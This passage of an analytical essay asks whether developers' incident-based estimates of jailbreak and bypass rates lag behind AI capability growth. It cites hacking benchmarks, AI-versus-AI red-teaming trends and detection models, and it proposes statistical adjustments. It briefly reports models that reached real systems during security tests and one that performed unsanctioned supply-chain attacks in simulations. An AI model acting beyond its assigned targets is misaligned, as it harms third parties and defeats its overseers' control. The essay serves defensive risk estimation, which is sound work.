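These calculations also assume a single jump followed by a constant rate. If attackers improve steadily, the estimate never catches up. If the bypass rate doubles every year and the developer discounts old data by 10% a month, the estimate will settle at about two thirds of the true rate. If the rate doubled every 4.7 months, the estimate would settle at 45%. Discounting faster would reduce this error but leave the developer with even fewer incidents to learn from.

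### How fast capabilities move

The 14 points a year in the table come from the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen at that rate since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. A developer that needs a year to notice a change would therefore be 14 points behind, slightly more than the gap between those two models.

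General capability is only a rough measure of what attackers can do, so the figures for hacking are more relevant. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

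Progress can also come in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). A jump of this size puts an incident-based estimate another seven months behind on the day attackers get access to the model.

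The evidence on finding new flaws is much weaker. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. Epoch AI could not determine how much of the rise came from Mythos being a better model and how much from more searching, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Counting vulnerabilities without accounting for the amount of searching is the same mistake as counting bypasses without knowing the exposure.

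Results came in December 2026 from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

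OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. So the change from never succeeding to always succeeding took about four months. A developer would need roughly that long to detect a tripling of incidents if it heard of every one.

That strongly supports the fourth premise, but AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results show what an attacker could gain from a bypass, not how hard a bypass is to achieve, so in the incident formula they bear on c, the chance that the model's help is enough for the attacker to cause harm, rather than on the bypass rate p. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report based its reassurance mainly on limited capabilities, and progress undermines that kind of reassurance fastest.

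### Safeguards improve too

The bypass rate depends on the safeguards as well as the attackers, and safeguards have been improving. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes of expert effort to break one system and seven hours to break another released six months later, a 40-fold increase. That is far faster than any of the capability trends, but it comes from one pair of models and one area of misuse.

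A lagging estimate can be too pessimistic. Suppose better tools make attackers three times as effective while new classifiers make bypasses 40 times harder. The bypass rate then falls to about a thirteenth of its former value, and a developer relying on last year's incidents would greatly overestimate it. To tell whether an old estimate is too high or too low, a developer has to know how both attackers and safeguards have changed.

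More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards either. Davies compared models' benchmark scores with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes most of the improvement to investment, for example in separate classifiers. Capability and resistance do seem to go together on FAR.AI's leaderboard, where the two models that resisted every attack, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 6 to 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the two that broke for under $300. But those are only four models, and the companies that made the stronger ones may also have spent more on protecting them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within a point of each other, yet Gemini cost almost five times as much to break.

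### Earlier warning from capability tests

If incidents arrive too late, a developer could instead rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, which it can run before releasing a model. These tests can also lag behind new capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple theoretical model of how far they lag.

They place all dangers on one scale of severity, y, and let r(y) be the sensitivity of the available tests at each level. The estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the AI system's true level is yₜ, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some lower level y is

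exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(yₜ − y)), and the estimate is on average 1/k below the truth. For example, if danger rises in step with Epoch AI's index and k is 0.2 per point, the estimate will on average be about five points too low, or about four months of progress. When a model is five points past a danger threshold, there is still a 37% chance that no test has detected the crossing.

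The lag is much longer if tests are missing. If nobody has built a test for the seven points just above the threshold, no test can detect the crossing until the models are seven points past it, which takes another six months. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. Their model has no false positives and reduces all dangers to a single scale, so it is better for understanding how tests fail than for predicting how badly they will fail.

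AISI has since encountered this kind of gap. The longest task in its main hacking suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. AISI then had to build harder tests, including Zero Energy, which its chief executive says it expected to last much longer than it did. Capability tests can give a warning before release only if someone starts building them well before they are needed.

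A second leading indicator is the difference in capability between attackers and the model they attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack other AI models in more than 600 pairings. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on a general knowledge benchmark. For a given target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the capability gap changed. It was high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target and fell sharply once the target was more capable.

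Attackers can use open-weight models, which keep improving after a safeguarded product is released. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. For hacking, AISI later found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. On these figures, even if a leading model's developer changed nothing, attackers would have free access to equally capable models within about half a year, and a red-team result from launch day would be out of date.

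It is uncertain how closely real bypass rates follow this curve. Panfilov and colleagues found a strong relation between a target's capability and its weakness (R² = 0.83), but only after excluding four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their capability would predict. Those exceptions support Davies's view that investment in safety can matter more than capability. Most of the targets were open models protected only by their training and a safety prompt, whereas leading products now have separate classifiers. The researchers also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. If so, a developer that relies on human testers could see its measured bypass rate fall while attackers with AI tools succeed more often.

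### Putting capability into the estimate

A developer can combine a leading indicator with its incident record by making capability a covariate. The simplest version is

log λ = log λ₀ + β × ΔC

Here λ₀ is the incident rate in the old record, ΔC is how far attackers' capability has risen since then, and β is the effect of each point of that rise. A similar term could account for changes in the safeguards, measured by replaying old attacks on the new system.

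Suppose the developer recorded six incidents in the past twelve months, or 0.5 a month, and attackers now gain access to a model 12 points more capable. The developer thinks each point raises the rate by about 5% but is very unsure, so it gives β a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. This leaves a 16% chance that more capability means fewer incidents. The predicted multiplier for the rate has a median of 1.8 and a 95% interval from 0.56 to 5.9. Its mean is about 2.2, because the high values pull the average up, so the expected rate rises to 1.09 incidents a month before any new incident occurs.

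The developer can turn this prediction into a prior for the new period by using a gamma distribution with the same mean and spread (a = 1.49, b = 1.36). This prior carries only as much weight as about six weeks of data, so new incidents can correct it quickly. The table compares this prior with an estimate that keeps the old record at full weight.

| | At release | After four months at 1.5 a month (6 incidents) | After four months at 0.5 a month (2 incidents) |
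|---|---|---|---|
| Old record only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted for capability | 1.09 | 1.40 | 0.65 |

If the rate has tripled, the adjusted estimate is close to the true rate after four months, while the estimate from the old record is half the true rate. If nothing has changed, the adjusted estimate is about double the true rate at release and 30% too high after four months. The risk of overestimating is usually worth accepting for serious misuse, but this depends on how much harm an underestimate would cause and how many harmless users the extra caution would block.

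A developer could also discount old data according to capability gains instead of by a fixed amount each month, halving a result's weight whenever the index rises by seven points. At the current pace, that would happen every six months. A sudden jump equal to seven months of progress would reduce the weight to 44% in a day, whereas monthly discounting would continue at the same rate.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reached a similar conclusion with less calculation. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

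One index shouldn't stand in for every factor, though. Better models can increase the number of attempts, the bypass rate and the chance that a bypass leads to harm, but each is best estimated from different data. Before release, capability tests can estimate the chance that a bypass leads to harm. An up-to-date red team can estimate the bypass rate within weeks. Only evidence from actual use can show how many people are trying and how many of them the developer fails to notice, so the lag is hardest to avoid for the number of attempts and the detection rate.

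### Why capability is a poor substitute for incidents

Attackers may not use a new capability, at least for a while. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Three months later, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is evidence against an immediate surge, because ordinary cyberattacks are so common that a large increase should show up quickly.

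A quiet summer is weaker evidence against a delayed rise in attacks than against an immediate one. Suppose that, if the warning is right, attacks start to rise after an exponentially distributed delay that averages six months. There would then be a 61% chance of seeing no rise in the first three months, and someone who began with a 50% belief in the warning should lower it to 38%. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. A quiet summer is also compatible with a rise in rare, serious attacks, which would take much longer to detect.

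Incidents can also reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. According to Martin, most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A benchmark of sophisticated exploits would not have predicted this. The models were misbehaving rather than helping attackers, but misuse could surprise developers just as much.

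The third premise of the lag argument is false for such surprises. It takes many incidents to show that a rate has tripled, but one can show that something is possible. If an event has a 0.1% chance in a given month under the old view and 10% under a new one, a single occurrence multiplies the odds of the new view by 100.

The response can also be quick. After these incidents, AISI built a simulation to test whether models would attack targets outside their assignment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested before its public release, did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. After an incident of its own, which it reported in August, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*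 (2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing by October 1. The response took two months, which is slow for a software patch but much quicker than waiting for enough incidents to estimate a rate.

Sometimes officials react too fast, as the US government arguably did when it restricted Claude Fable 5 over one narrow bypass. The software developer Willison (2026) complained that officials looked ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. A government can be slow to notice a change in the rate and still overreact to one memorable case, so such overreaction doesn't refute the lag argument. But it does show that responding faster to every incident would be the wrong way to fix the lag.

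Forecasts based on capability can be badly wrong. An analyst who used AISI's November 2025 doubling time would have predicted that, after a year, models could complete hacking tasks 2.8 times as long. The February 2026 doubling time would have given a prediction of 5.9 times. Both were apparently too low, and so was the institute's expectation for Zero Energy. Forecasts can just as easily be too high, for instance if someone took the surge in recorded vulnerabilities as a measure of how much better Mythos was at finding them. The covariate should therefore enter the model with wide uncertainty.

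On balance, the lag argument is right about rare, serious misuse if a developer relies on incident counts alone. The delay is then probably between four months and a year, long enough for one or two model generations to pass. The argument is much weaker against a developer that also tests every week with current attack methods, and it hardly applies to high-volume misuse.

### Data that would settle the question

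The missing evidence is a dated record of attempts, bypasses and detections across several model releases. For each bypass, it would need to show when the bypass happened, when somebody noticed it, which technique it used, and which model and safeguard versions it worked against. Version numbers matter because capability can change between releases. After AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview, a later version became the first model to complete both of AISI's older simulated networks.

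With such a record, an analyst could forecast the next quarter's bypasses each month from past incidents, from current red-team results, and from incidents adjusted for capability. A year later, when most late reports had arrived, the analyst could check which forecasts had given the highest probability to what happened. If the lag argument is correct, the forecasts from past incidents should do worst in the months after a major release and catch up later. If they do as well as the others even in those months, the lag has little practical importance.

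A developer could also use the record to estimate β instead of guessing it. Suppose it has data on eight releases, spread evenly over 26 points of the index, with six recorded incidents each. The standard error of β would be about 0.017, small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.05 from zero. With only two releases 12 points apart, the standard error would be 0.048, nearly as large as the effect, and the developer would learn little about β.

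Two problems could make data from even eight releases misleading. Capability has risen so steadily that the effects of anything else that grew over the same period, such as the number of users, would look like effects of capability. Comparing models of different capability in the same month would help separate these effects, but several companies would have to share their records. Detection may also have improved as models did, which would make incidents appear to increase. Developers could correct for this by planting test bypasses in every release and recording how many their monitoring caught and how soon.
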